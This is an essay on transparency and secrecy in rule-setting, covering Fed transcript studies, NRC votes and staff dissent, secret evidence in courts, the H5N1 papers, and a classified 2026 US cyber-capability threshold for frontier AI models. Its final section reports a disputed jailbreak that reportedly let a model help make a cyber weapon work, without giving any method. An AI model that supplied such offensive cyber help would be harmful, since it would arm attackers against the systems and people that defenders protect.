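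From the 1970s, Fed staff taped the committee's meetings to help them write the minutes. Staff reused the tapes, as members believed, but kept typed transcripts without the members' knowledge. Most members learned of this only in October 1993, when Henry Gonzalez, who chaired the House banking committee, was pressing the Fed to be more open. Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chair, had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed nevertheless agreed to release the old transcripts and later extended the policy to new ones, with a delay of five years. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought they were speaking privately with what the same people said once they expected publication.

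Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, studied the Federal Reserve's rate-setting meetings from 1989 to 1997. At each meeting Greenspan proposed a rate, the others responded and then the committee voted. After 1993, members became less likely to disagree with his proposal aloud, even after allowing for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. Votes served as a check. The Fed had published them all along, so publishing the transcripts should not have affected them, and in Meade and Stasavage's model it did not.

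The loss of open disagreement matters more because much of it never appears in the votes. Meade (2005) found that members dissented in 7.5% of votes under Greenspan but disagreed about the short-term rate in roughly 30% of their contributions to the discussion. Most of those who objected in discussion then voted with the chair or had no vote that year.

The raw counts give a less clear picture than the model. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) compares 32 meetings before 1993 with 32 after it. Voting members' spoken dissents fell from 48 to 27, but their dissenting votes fell proportionally more, from 35 to 13. The release of transcripts can't easily explain the fall in dissenting votes, because votes were already public. If another cause, such as Greenspan's growing authority, reduced dissenting votes, it could have reduced spoken dissent too. Meade and Stasavage's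 controls account for changes in the economy much better than for changes in members' deference to the chair.

Swank and colleagues suggest that some of the debate moved into private meetings. In their model, experts who want to look competent hide their disagreements, because outsiders assume that competent people reach the same answer. Having to deliberate in public therefore gives them a reason to meet privately first. Greenspan had predicted this. Laurence Meyer, who joined the Fed's board in 1996, recalled that the chair visited the other governors before meetings to explain his views. Later, the governors held a frank discussion on the Monday before each meeting, without the presidents of the regional Reserve Banks. Spoken dissents by governors fell from 17 to 5, a much steeper drop than among the presidents. This fits the theory, but nobody knows how many of these private conversations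 took place before 1993.

### Discipline and conformity

Publicity could also make members prepare better. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) tried to measure both this discipline effect and conformity, the urge to fit in. They used the transcripts of 149 meetings under Greenspan, about 5.5 million words. A computer program grouped words that tend to occur together into 40 topics and estimated how much of each member's speech went to each topic. The researchers also counted words, questions, separate statements and numbers.

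They compared the four years before the change with the four years after it, for the 19 members serving at the time. In the part of the meeting where members debate what to do, the average member used about 30% more words and 45% more numbers after 1993, but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members were reading out more prepared remarks and responding less to each other.

A simple comparison like this can mislead. The economy changed over those years, and the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interruptions. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newcomers with veterans. A veteran already has a reputation, whereas a newcomer still has to earn one and should react more strongly to an audience. Their equation was:

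y = α + δ + η × experience + φ × (after 1993 × experience) + error

Here y measures one member's speech at one meeting, such as how many numbers they used. The term α captures that member's usual habits, and δ captures anything that affected everyone at that meeting, including the state of the economy. Experience is the member's years in the Federal Reserve system, and η is its effect up to 1993. The figure of interest is φ, the change in the effect of a year's experience after 1993.

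For numbers spoken in the first part of the meeting, where members describe the economy, φ was −0.21. Compared with a colleague with 20 more years in the system, a newcomer therefore used about 4.2 more numbers per meeting (20 × 0.21) than the earlier pattern would suggest. Members had averaged only about eight before 1993. Newcomers also raised a wider range of topics in this part, which looks like discipline, since they prepared these remarks in advance.

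In the policy debate that followed, where members had to react to Greenspan's proposal, the newcomers grew quieter relative to veterans, making about a third fewer statements and asking about half as many questions. They also kept to a narrower range of topics and became slightly less likely to voice dissent. The dissent result is fragile, because it loses statistical significance when the program uses 70 topics instead of 40, but the fall in questions is large and consistent with it.

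Hansen and colleagues weighed discipline against conformity by borrowing the idea behind ranking web pages by their links. A member counts as influential if the topics they raise turn up later in the speech of other influential members. By this measure, newcomers gained influence after 1993. Their influence on Greenspan from one meeting to the next rose by between 2% and 12%, depending on the method. The researchers conclude that discipline was at least as strong as conformity. That may be right, but members can take up a colleague's topic without being persuaded, and the researchers don't claim that interest rate decisions were any better as a result.

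Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tackle that harder question with 5,570 recommendations from 1970 to 2008. In their model each member has an imperfect idea of whether the economy is in a boom, which calls for tighter policy, or a recession, which calls for looser policy. A member with no concern for reputation recommends tightening if

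probability of a boom > π

where π measures how much the member dislikes tightening by mistake. Someone with a π of 0.7 would need to be more than 70% sure of a boom. Such a person also wants outsiders to regard them as an unbiased expert, so once their words are public they have a reason to lower the bar.

This restraint on personal leanings, which Iaryczower and colleagues call mimicking, generally outweighed the harm from conformity. Members disagreed with the chair less, as in the earlier studies, but on the whole they were more likely to recommend the right policy. Publicity helped in recessions and hurt in booms, and the overall gain assumes that mistakes in either direction are equally bad. The result also depends more on assumptions than the simple counts do, because nobody can observe the right policy directly and the model estimates it largely from patterns in the recommendations.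 It is still a good reason not to treat every fall in dissent as a loss, since some of the missing dissent may have been personal bias.

All of these studies concern a single committee, and nearly all of their evidence on the 1993 change comes from the years when the committee had an unusually dominant chairman.

### Whether to name the voters, and when

Anyone who knows that four of nine Australian board members wanted a rate a quarter of a point lower can calculate the skew without knowing their names, so an unattributed count gives markets most of what they need. Australia's review argued roughly this, saying that the count shows how close the decision was, according to The Adviser. A body can also publish arguments without names, and readers can still assess them. In May 2026, the board's only dissenter thought that the economy was less stretched than colleagues believed, that a long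 war threatened demand more than inflation, and that inflation could return to target without another rate rise, according to investingLive (2026).

Attaching names to votes matters when members are to be held individually responsible, as in Tucker's committee of equals. Without names, the public cannot tell whether a member has been repeatedly wrong, or has voted one way and spoken another. People may also guess who voted which way. After the Reserve Bank of Australia published its first split vote, of 6–3, the outside members were unlikely to have voted together against the governor, her deputy and the head of the Treasury, according to one analysis on Action Forex. Such guesses may attribute to a member a position they never held.

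The main argument for anonymity is that it protects members from pressure to depart from their best judgment. The ECB has long argued that without it, home countries would press its rate-setters, most of whom head national central banks, to vote for national interests. The American research gives this worry some support. Iaryczower and colleagues found that once regional Reserve Bank presidents expected their debates to be published, they favoured lower rates when unemployment in their own districts was high relative to the national average. As relative local unemployment rose across the range in the data, the typical president's recommendation moved from 0.14 percentage points above the rate adopted to 0.14 below it. There was no such clear pattern while the debates were private. The presidents were supposed to set policy for the whole country, but the prospect of being read at home seems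 to have made them give more weight to local conditions.

Anonymity is easier to defend for committee members whose constituencies could punish them for serving the general public than for specialists with secure jobs and no regional constituency.

Delaying publication gives members only limited protection. The Fed's transcripts appear after five years, too late to move markets or embarrass anyone before the next meeting, but members still changed how they spoke because they cared about their long-term reputations. A delay may still be worthwhile for information that stops being sensitive, such as the Bank of England's financial-stability records about a struggling bank, but it won't make people speak as freely as they would in private.

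Members of the Bank's interest-rate committee used to spend the first day of each meeting in open discussion and the second reading out prepared explanations of their votes. After the Warsh review, the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day only. Hansen and colleagues think this is sensible because members have already done their thinking by then, so publicity can only make them explain it better. It also fits Lerner and Tetlock's findings about when accountability improves judgement. But outsiders can't check whether the reasons a member reads out are the ones that persuaded them the day before.

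Ellen Meade, whose data made much of this research possible, discussed with the journalist Kathleen Hays in 2026 whether Warsh might apply to the Fed the advice he gave the Bank of England. If he did, the public would lose transcripts of the Fed's exploratory debate, the only kind of evidence that showed how much disagreement was behind unanimous votes. The Fed could offset part of that loss by publishing a signed paragraph from each member, as the Bank now does. On the evidence so far, prompt, signed reasons for a final position do more good than harm, while the benefits and harms of publishing transcripts of people thinking aloud are more evenly balanced.

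### Votes and staff dissent at a nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies similar methods to rules in the ordinary sense. Its commissioners (up to five) have long voted in writing on staff proposals. Each fills in a sheet with a vote and comments, and the NRC usually publishes the sheets with the staff's paper and the resulting instructions.

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the NRC asked American nuclear plants to recalculate the floods and earthquakes they might face. Its staff then drafted a rule that would have required plants to protect their emergency equipment against the recalculated hazards. In January 2019 the commissioners voted 3–2 to remove that requirement and deal with the hazards plant by plant. Jeff Baran, one of the two dissenters, objected that plants could now prepare for outdated hazards instead of the current ones at their sites. Anyone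 can compare the staff's draft with the five written votes and see who made the change and why. Baran's objection would have been much harder to find if the NRC had published only a preamble written for the majority.

When votes are signed, people with power over the members can also see how each one voted. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the commissioners, who said he was given no cause. Nothing suggests that a particular vote was the reason. But if a president can dismiss commissioners at will, he can use signed votes to decide whom to dismiss, just as the public can use them to decide whom to question, and members may write their votes with that in mind.

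Central banks' records mostly leave out the staff, who usually know the evidence best. An agency may prefer to hide staff doubts, as the blacked-out power-line studies showed. The NRC has had two procedures for raising such doubts. An employee who is asked to approve a document and disagrees with it can file a non-concurrence, which managers have to answer in writing. An employee who objects to an established position can file a differing professional opinion, which goes to a panel that includes someone from a list the employee proposes. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal.

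Michael Peck used the second procedure in 2013. He had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast, and argued that new findings about nearby faults meant the plant no longer met the earthquake requirements of its licence. The panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal in 2014. Outsiders could still read his argument alongside the agency's reply and judge whether the reply answered it.

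An employee can ask the NRC to release the file when a case ends, and officials first remove anything too sensitive to publish. They remove fairly little when the dispute is about geology, but would remove much more if the employee's objection rested on how an attacker could get into the plant.

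## Giving reasons when the evidence is classified or dangerous to publish

When officials remove pages from a file before publishing it, readers have to trust that the pages were too sensitive to release, and sometimes they weren't. In 1971 Erwin Griswold, who represented the US government in the Supreme Court, argued that newspapers would endanger national security by printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The newspapers won the case and printed them. In 1989 Griswold wrote that he had never seen any trace of a threat from the publication, and that officials who classify too much mostly want to avoid embarrassment.

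Ordinary caution leads to over-classification too. Elizabeth Goitein and David Shapiro argued in *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (2011) that officials almost never get into trouble for classifying a harmless document. An official who releases a harmful one, however, may lose a career. Before a rule-setter relies on secrecy, someone other than the classifying official should check what needs protecting. Courts and governments have tried several substitutes for publishing what must stay secret. Many of these come from cases about individuals, such as terrorism suspects, and fit general rules less well.

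### Telling people the gist

A gist is a summary of secret evidence that gives the affected party enough information to answer it. The European Court of Human Rights' *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom*, decided in February 2009, shows how much information is enough. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial. They could appeal to a special commission, but it relied partly on evidence that neither they nor their own lawyers could see. The detainees argued that this was unfair if the secret evidence was decisive and they had not received even a summary of it. The government answered that the material it had disclosed gave each man enough information to defend himself.

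The judges considered each man's case separately. Some knew that the government accused them of, for example, buying particular telecommunications equipment or meeting named suspects at stated times and places. Because these men could have offered an alibi, the judges found their hearings fair. Two others had seen evidence that they had moved or raised large sums of money, but not the evidence that linked the money to terrorism. They most needed to answer that link, so the judges ruled in their favour. A gist can leave out a lot as long as it includes the step on which the decision depends.

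In June 2009 nine judges of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously followed that ruling in *AF (No 3)*, as Macdonald (2009) reports in *New Judgment*. The case concerned three men under control orders, which restricted where suspects could live and whom they could meet. A person under such an order had to receive enough information about the allegations to give effective instructions in reply, according to the Law Gazette's *Closed material*. The government could still protect its sources, and it could drop an order if it didn't want to disclose more. The Home Secretary later did this for at least two of the three men. A regulator could likewise drop a rule whose main reason it can't summarise, but the people whom the rule protects would lose that protection.

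European Union law sets a similar minimum. In *ZZ* (2013), about a French-Algerian man whom Britain refused to admit, the Court of Justice held that he must in any event be told the essence of the grounds against him. Six weeks later, in *Kadi II*, the same court held that a summary of reasons is not enough without evidence to support it. The EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because a United Nations committee had listed him as a supporter of al-Qaeda and supplied a summary of its reasons. The judges found one allegation too vague because it did not identify the Albanian firms through which he had supposedly funded extremists. Other allegations were specific, and Kadi had answered them in detail, but the EU authorities produced no evidence for them, even though the judges would have read confidential material themselves. The court therefore upheld the annulment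 of his listing.

American law guarantees less. Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought wind farm projects near a US Navy training site in Oregon, and in 2012 President Obama ordered it to sell them on security grounds. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and reply to it. This right is valuable when officials have relied mainly on unclassified material, but the court did not require a summary of the classified evidence, so a company gains little when that evidence is decisive.

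The British right to a gist also has a limit that matters for rule-setting. In 2025 police at a port used counter-terrorism powers to seize the phone of Fahad Ansari, a solicitor, and copied about 15 years of his data. *Policing Disclosure* (Tan, 2026) explains that the High Court held he had no right to a gist of the secret material behind the decision because the seizure did not depend on an allegation against him and imposed no continuing obligations on him. The judge also refused to order a lesser summary. If a gist is the least a person needs in order to answer, anything less would damage security without making the hearing fair. A general rule does not depend on an allegation against anyone either, so a firm that must obey a threshold based on secret evidence would probably struggle to claim a gist in an English court, though a legislature could still require one.

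### Reviewers with a security clearance

The reader of a summary can't check whether the evidence supports it. Britain addresses this with special advocates, security-cleared barristers who see the secret material and argue on behalf of the person who isn't allowed to see it. The advocate can challenge the evidence and argue that the government should disclose more of it. But the advocate doesn't take instructions from that person and, after reading the secret material, generally can't discuss the case with them. If the file places a suspect in Karachi on a certain day, the advocate can't ask the suspect where they were that day.

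Special advocates have complained about this for two decades. The European Court of Human Rights records that in the mid-2000s nine of the 13 serving advocates told a parliamentary committee that they could do very little in closed hearings without effective instructions. The campaign group Justice told the same court that an earlier Canadian system let the cleared lawyer stay in contact with the person even after seeing the secrets. Canada's example suggests that the British ban on such contact is a choice about how much risk to accept, although a careless question from a lawyer could reveal a source.

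Other complaints are about resources. In April 2024, 25 special advocates, most of those in practice, told the Attorney General that they could not in good conscience accept new appointments, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024). The government had not responded to the 20 recommendations that Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge, made in a review published in November 2022. Pay rates had not changed since 2001. The UK Government's *Government response to the independent report*, published that May, defended closed procedures as a proper balance between open justice and national security. Almost every special advocate then wrote to express disappointment, partly because there was still no database of closed judgments, the UK Human Rights Blog (2024) reports. Without one, an advocate may not know how a judge decided the same point in an earlier closed case. The Attorney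 General was still recruiting special advocates in 2025, as 3 Raymond Buildings' *Attorney General’s Panel of Special Advocates* (2025) shows.

An incident in January 2026 raised doubts about whether the government respects the advocates' independence. Abu Faraj al-Libi, whom the United States holds at Guantanamo Bay, is suing the British government for alleged complicity in his torture. His special advocate, Rachel Toney, still had secret papers from a similar case and had used them to win rulings on how widely the government must search for documents. According to Mr Justice Chamberlain (2026) in *Al-Libi v Home Office & others*, government staff, including someone from the opposing legal team, went to her chambers while she was out and removed papers from her safe. They did so less than an hour after emailing her, although she had replied that she wanted to be present and did not consent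 to their taking her notes.

Chamberlain did not find an unlawful search. Staff at the chambers had let the team in, nobody had read the papers, and the intelligence service had a genuine security reason for wanting them back. He also agreed that an advocate needs permission to use secret documents from one case in another. But he found no basis for the suspicion some officials had voiced that Toney had behaved improperly, and he was troubled that government security staff thought they could take back an advocate's notes at any time. The support office that is supposed to work independently for special advocates had not resisted. He put off deciding on further steps until the government finishes an internal review, according to Matrix Chambers' *Judgment on Government Legal Department Removal of Sensitive Material from Special Advocate*, a summary from the chambers of al-Libi's counsel.

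A cleared reviewer of a general rule would face the same problem if the rule-setter controlled the reviewer's papers, computer or clearance. Toney was effective largely because she remembered an earlier case and had the documents to prove it. A reviewer who had to hand everything back after each decision would struggle to notice that an agency had treated similar evidence differently two years earlier.

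Governments may also refuse to let cleared outsiders examine the evidence for a policy. In 2012 British ministers wanted to extend closed hearings to ordinary civil claims, and they could choose who reviewed the supporting material. They showed it to the official who independently reviews terrorism laws, but the Home Secretary would not let some special advocates, the reviewers most likely to disagree, see it. A parliamentary committee was disappointed because the advocates' view would have been the best available evidence on whether the change was needed.

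### Judges who read alone, and judges who decline to

A judge can also read the secret evidence privately, as the D.C. Circuit did with the blacked-out power-line studies. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), by contrast, the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold an accident report that no judge had read. A bomber had crashed in 1948 while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers had sued. When the report became public decades later, it described neglected maintenance and revealed little or nothing about the equipment. A federal appeals court ruled in 2005 that the Air Force had not defrauded the justices, because it could have thought other details about the aircraft were sensitive. Even so, a judge who had read the report could have considered releasing the parts about maintenance.

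Private inspection works best on questions like that one, where the judge compares a document with the reason for hiding it, and less well when the judge has to decide whether the document is right. In 1999 the D.C. Circuit reviewed the State Department's designation of the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group, as a terrorist organisation. The judges read a record that the group had been given no chance to answer, and wrote that they were reaching no judgment on whether any of it was true. A judge reading a technical file alone would probably be just as unable to say whether it was right. Ralph Striker found the apparent error in EPA's cement tests by using expertise he had gained from designing emission controls for a living.

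A court can avoid secret evidence by deciding on the public record. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an Act of Congress that would bar TikTok from the United States unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The government had filed classified evidence that TikTok and its lawyers could not see, but the justices said in a footnote that they had not used it. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, welcomed this. He wrote that secret evidence raises obvious constitutional concerns, because people should normally be able to show that the case against them is false. He thought there might be a fair way to handle such evidence and suggested that Congress or the committee that drafts court rules consider the question.

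This approach lets anyone read what the justices relied on and challenge their reasoning. But it protected TikTok less than it might seem to, because the justices set a low standard for the public evidence. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand its users' data because China had better ways to get such information. The justices deferred to Congress's reasonable prediction that China might do so, based on what Chinese law allows and on China's record of collecting data about Americans. They did not require proof that China had ever demanded TikTok's data. A stricter standard would have pressured the government to produce its secret evidence or lose.

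The case concerned a statute, which legislators can pass after classified briefings without giving reasons. An agency that wanted to defend a rule on the public record alone would have to plan from the start to build an argument from open sources that is strong enough to support the rule, and use the classified material to check it. If the classified material supported a different conclusion, publishing only the open-source argument would be misleading.

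### A public rule with restricted details

The NRC has to tell the owners of nuclear plants what kind of attack to prepare for without telling attackers what the plants can't withstand. A public rule describes this "design basis threat" in general terms, including several teams entering at different points, attackers willing to die, truck and boat bombs, and cyber attacks. Restricted documents give the plants the details. The NRC did not at first put its post-2001 changes through a public process. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that sued alongside a local organisation, says the NRC agreed to do so after the lawsuit.

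Because the outline was public, outsiders could see that the rule did not cover attacks from the air. One group petitioned the NRC to require shields of steel beams and netting around reactors, and the attorneys general of seven states supported it. The NRC refused in 2007, reasoning that private guards can't reasonably fight off an airliner, that other federal agencies would stop most such attacks, and that safety measures at the plants would limit the damage. It also cited its own unpublished engineering studies, which it said confirmed that a crash was unlikely both to damage a reactor core and to release radioactivity that could affect public health.

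In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), Judges Hall and Thomas disagreed about whether this was good enough. All three judges on the panel accepted that the NRC could rely on secret information, because the Atomic Energy Act lets it protect security details. Judge Hall, writing for the majority, found the NRC's conclusions plausible and upheld the rule. She also accepted some reasons that the NRC had first spelled out in its court brief, on the ground that they fitted the published ones, which was generous by the standards of the *Chenery* rule.

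Judge Thomas dissented because the NRC had neither rebutted nor mentioned several public studies, some of which it had commissioned, that warned an aircraft could cause severe damage. One described a possible meltdown. The NRC had also not offered the judges its own secret studies, even privately or with parts blacked out, so they had to "accept on faith" that those studies supported the rule. Thomas's argument seems the stronger one. An agency that relies on secret evidence still has to answer public evidence against its rule, and the NRC could have said, without revealing any weakness, whether it thought the older studies had used outdated assumptions or overlooked new safety measures.

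The public outline gave people enough information to argue about aircraft, but not about details such as how many attackers a plant should be ready for. In 2009 the NRC did require designers of new reactors to assess the impact of a large airliner. In a related dispute, a local group later asked for a closed hearing on sensitive security information, which would have let outsiders test some of it. The Ninth Circuit refused the request in *Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Comm'n*.

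### Publishing later

Some information, such as news of one bank's shortage of cash, is dangerous to publish only for a while. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee watches for threats to the financial system as a whole and can set general requirements, such as extra capital for banks. By law, the Bank must publish a record of each meeting within six weeks, including a summary of the committee's deliberations. The committee may withhold information if publishing it would be against the public interest.

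The Bank had used delayed disclosure before the committee existed. In October 2008 it began lending secretly to Royal Bank of Scotland and HBOS, at one point nearly £62 billion. It disclosed this in November 2009, after both banks had repaid the money. Secrecy very probably helped to prevent a panic, and the later disclosure allowed Parliament and the press to judge the decision. But Lloyds shareholders had voted in November 2008 to take over HBOS without knowing about the loans, and the disclosure came too late for them to reconsider.

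A rule-setter that delays publication should at least say that it is withholding something and set a date to review the decision. Otherwise nobody will know what to ask for. Delay doesn't help when evidence stays dangerous. Evidence of a bank's troubles can be published once they pass, but a method for causing harm may work just as well in ten years, or better if the equipment becomes cheaper.

### Reasons that stay inside government

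When officials cannot publish their reasons, they can still write them down for each other. Ashley Deeks points out in *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020) that American officials often do this. Their readers include the staff who carry out a decision, allied governments and future administrations. Officials may also write for an imagined public that would judge them if the document came out. Deeks claims that, compared with giving no reasons, the practice improves decisions, constrains the people who make them and strengthens their legitimacy, though less than publication would. She accepts that public reasons are almost always better.

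The modest version of this claim is plausible, because someone who has to write out an argument may notice a gap in it, and a successor can find out why a threshold was set where it was. The usual objection is that insiders share the decider's outlook. They have often had the same training, read the same intelligence and worked towards the same goal, so they may miss a weakness that would be obvious to an outsider. Lerner and Tetlock's findings on accountability support the objection, since insiders usually know what their colleagues want to hear.

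The Justice Department's secret memo on torture is evidence both for and against the value of giving reasons in secret. In August 2002 its Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the rest of the executive, defined torture so narrowly that interrogators could inflict severe pain without it counting as torture. The office explained its reasoning at length, and for a long time the officials who read the memo, many of whom wanted permission, did not object strongly enough to change anything. Jack Goldsmith took over the office in October 2003 and concluded that the reasoning was badly flawed, which he could do because his predecessors had written it down. He withdrew the memo in June 2004, shortly after it had leaked and caused an outcry, so outside pressure may have mattered as much as his reading.

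Deeks suggests that Congress could pass a law requiring the executive to give its reasons in secret, which would let someone outside the executive read them. Legislators from another party are less likely to share the decision-maker's assumptions, but they usually have few technical staff, and secrecy rules may stop them from asking an expert for help.

### The bird flu papers

The methods above mostly depend on a government holding the evidence and being able to decide who sees it. In 2011 two teams of scientists, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between mammals. The American government had helped fund the work but had not classified it. The scientists had sent their papers to journals, and one had already described his results at a conference. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside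 experts, whether the journals should publish.

The board, which could only advise, unanimously recommended in December 2011 that the journals publish the general findings but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. Early in 2012 it published its reasons in both journals. It argued that the potential harm from a pandemic outweighed the benefits of full publication, but that health officials needed to know the virus could change in this way. Readers could follow and dispute this argument without seeing the experiments. Critics replied that the details would help scientists spot dangerous changes in wild viruses. In February, a meeting convened by the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

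In March 2012 the board read revised versions and reversed itself, voting unanimously for full publication of the Wisconsin paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of the Rotterdam paper. It explained that the revised papers seemed less immediately useful to someone planning an attack than it had feared, and that countries needed to share such findings to prepare for a pandemic. Officials had also failed to find a workable way to give the restricted details only to the scientists and health authorities who needed them. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

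Because the split was published, readers learned that one paper worried a third of the board. Publishing it also gave a platform to a dissenter, Michael Osterholm, who had voted against publishing the Rotterdam paper. In a letter that soon leaked, he complained that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers in a way that favoured the outcome. Officials rejected the charge. Outsiders couldn't settle the dispute, but they knew what it was about, which they would not have learned if the board had announced only that it had changed its mind.

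The board could reverse its advice to withhold the papers, and did so within four months, but nobody could have recalled them once they were published. That is a good argument for restricting hazardous evidence at first while reviewers examine it. Restriction works only if a system already exists for sharing the evidence with the right people. The board's first recommendation depended on such a system, and the lack of one helped push the decision towards full publication.

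The Dutch government had some legal power over unclassified research. It required the Rotterdam team to get an export licence before sending its revised paper to the American journal, and granted one in April. Such a requirement can stop a scientist from sending a file abroad, but the government can enforce it without telling the public why the file is dangerous. The board explained the danger in its published statement.

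### Hiding the rule itself

In all these cases the public could read at least an outline of the decision. A government can also hide the rule itself. Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*, illustrates the difference with policing. Few people object if a judge keeps a particular search warrant secret while police carry it out, but hardly anyone would accept secret law on when the police may search. The first kind of secrecy hides how officials apply a rule whose limits everyone knows, but when the rule itself is secret, people can't tell whether officials are obeying any limits at all.

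American security agencies have relied on secret rules. After 2001 the government barred people on its No-Fly List from boarding aircraft but kept secret the basic criteria for adding or removing names. Without knowing the criteria, passengers couldn't argue that they were unreasonable or that officials had misapplied them, and legislators and voters had no text to object to.

Secrecy is sometimes useful because people who know the exact threshold may find it easier to stay just below it. Manes therefore doesn't treat all secret rules as equally bad. He asks how strongly the rule affects people outside government, how novel and unforeseeable it is, how much detail officials disclose, how long the secrecy will last, and how deep it goes. The nuclear threat rule does fairly well on these tests, since the public knows that it exists and what kinds of attack it covers. Executive Order 14409 is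 a harder case because the threshold itself is classified.

American freedom-of-information law normally lets agencies withhold internal advice so that staff can speak frankly, but they may not withhold their "working law", meaning the rules and interpretations they actually apply. The Supreme Court drew this line in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), a case about memos in which the top lawyer at the federal labour board decided whether to pursue complaints. The public could read memos refusing to pursue a complaint, because a refusal ended the matter and was therefore a final decision, but the agency could keep secret the memos that sent a complaint forward, because they only began a case.

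The working-law doctrine has two large gaps. First, it doesn't cover legal advice that an agency follows but hasn't formally adopted. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit let the Justice Department withhold an opinion on how the FBI could obtain telephone records, because the FBI had not adopted the opinion's reasoning as its own. Second, the doctrine limits only the exemption for internal advice, so an agency can still withhold its working law under the separate exemption for properly classified documents.

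Classified legal reasoning occasionally comes out because officials have already defended it in public. Also in 2014, a federal appeals court in New York ordered the government to release much of a memo on the killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen, in a drone strike in Yemen. Officials had already defended such strikes as legal in speeches and in a leaked paper they later officially released, and the judges held that the government could no longer keep the same legal analysis secret. The ruling stops officials from publishing only a flattering version of their reasons, but it may also lead them to publish no reasons at all unless a statute requires it.

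## The classified US threshold for frontier AI models

In June 2026 the US government set out to set an AI capability threshold whose level would be classified. Two months earlier Anthropic, an AI developer, had announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to complete two tasks.

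US officials had to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how well AI models carry out cyber operations and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency, a military intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

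The agencies also had to design a "voluntary framework". Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The government had earlier considered 90 days, according to Mondaq. The order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

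Congress gave EPA a public-health standard for setting soot limits, but the NSA director has no comparable instruction. The order refers to "advanced cyber capabilities" but doesn't specify how much danger is too much, so even someone with a security clearance would have little to judge the threshold against.

### The June restrictions

Before the framework existed, the government restricted two companies' models by other means. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use Mythos 5 or its public version, Fable 5. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that later sued to obtain the framework. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut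 off both models for everyone.

The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the letter, its reason or its legal basis.

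Bloomberg printed the letter four days later. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as China and Russia, and a statute on interim controls over emerging technology. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. The letter also restricted foreign nationals from every country, including those the regulation doesn't mention.

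The fullest public defence came from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who had left the government. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, compares his account with Anthropic's. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only after the company refused. Anthropic answered that the technique had uncovered a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too. A competent tester with access to both models could probably have settled much of that disagreement, but the government published no finding on it.

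On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June Commerce lifted all the restrictions. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which five Democratic senators signed, complains that the two sides negotiated this outcome out of public view. The government did not disclose who the trusted partners were or how it had chosen them.

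OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, on the same day as the second letter, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had asked it to limit the release. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes the company calling the limit a "short-term step" while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff it was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July. The government issued no public order for the limited release, so the public knows about it only from OpenAI and the press.

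The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was well placed to publish some evidence, because it tests new models with their developers and reports publicly on what they can do. But administration officials told CAISI to pause those reports while they put the executive order into effect, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Gizmodo. If the account is right, the government stopped publishing its own test results just as it began to act on secret results. The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources, so the instruction is less certain than the other events described here.

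### A finished framework that stayed private

On 3 August a White House official said the framework was finished. The order had not classified it, and observers expected to read it. But the official told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The same report describes the threshold as classified.

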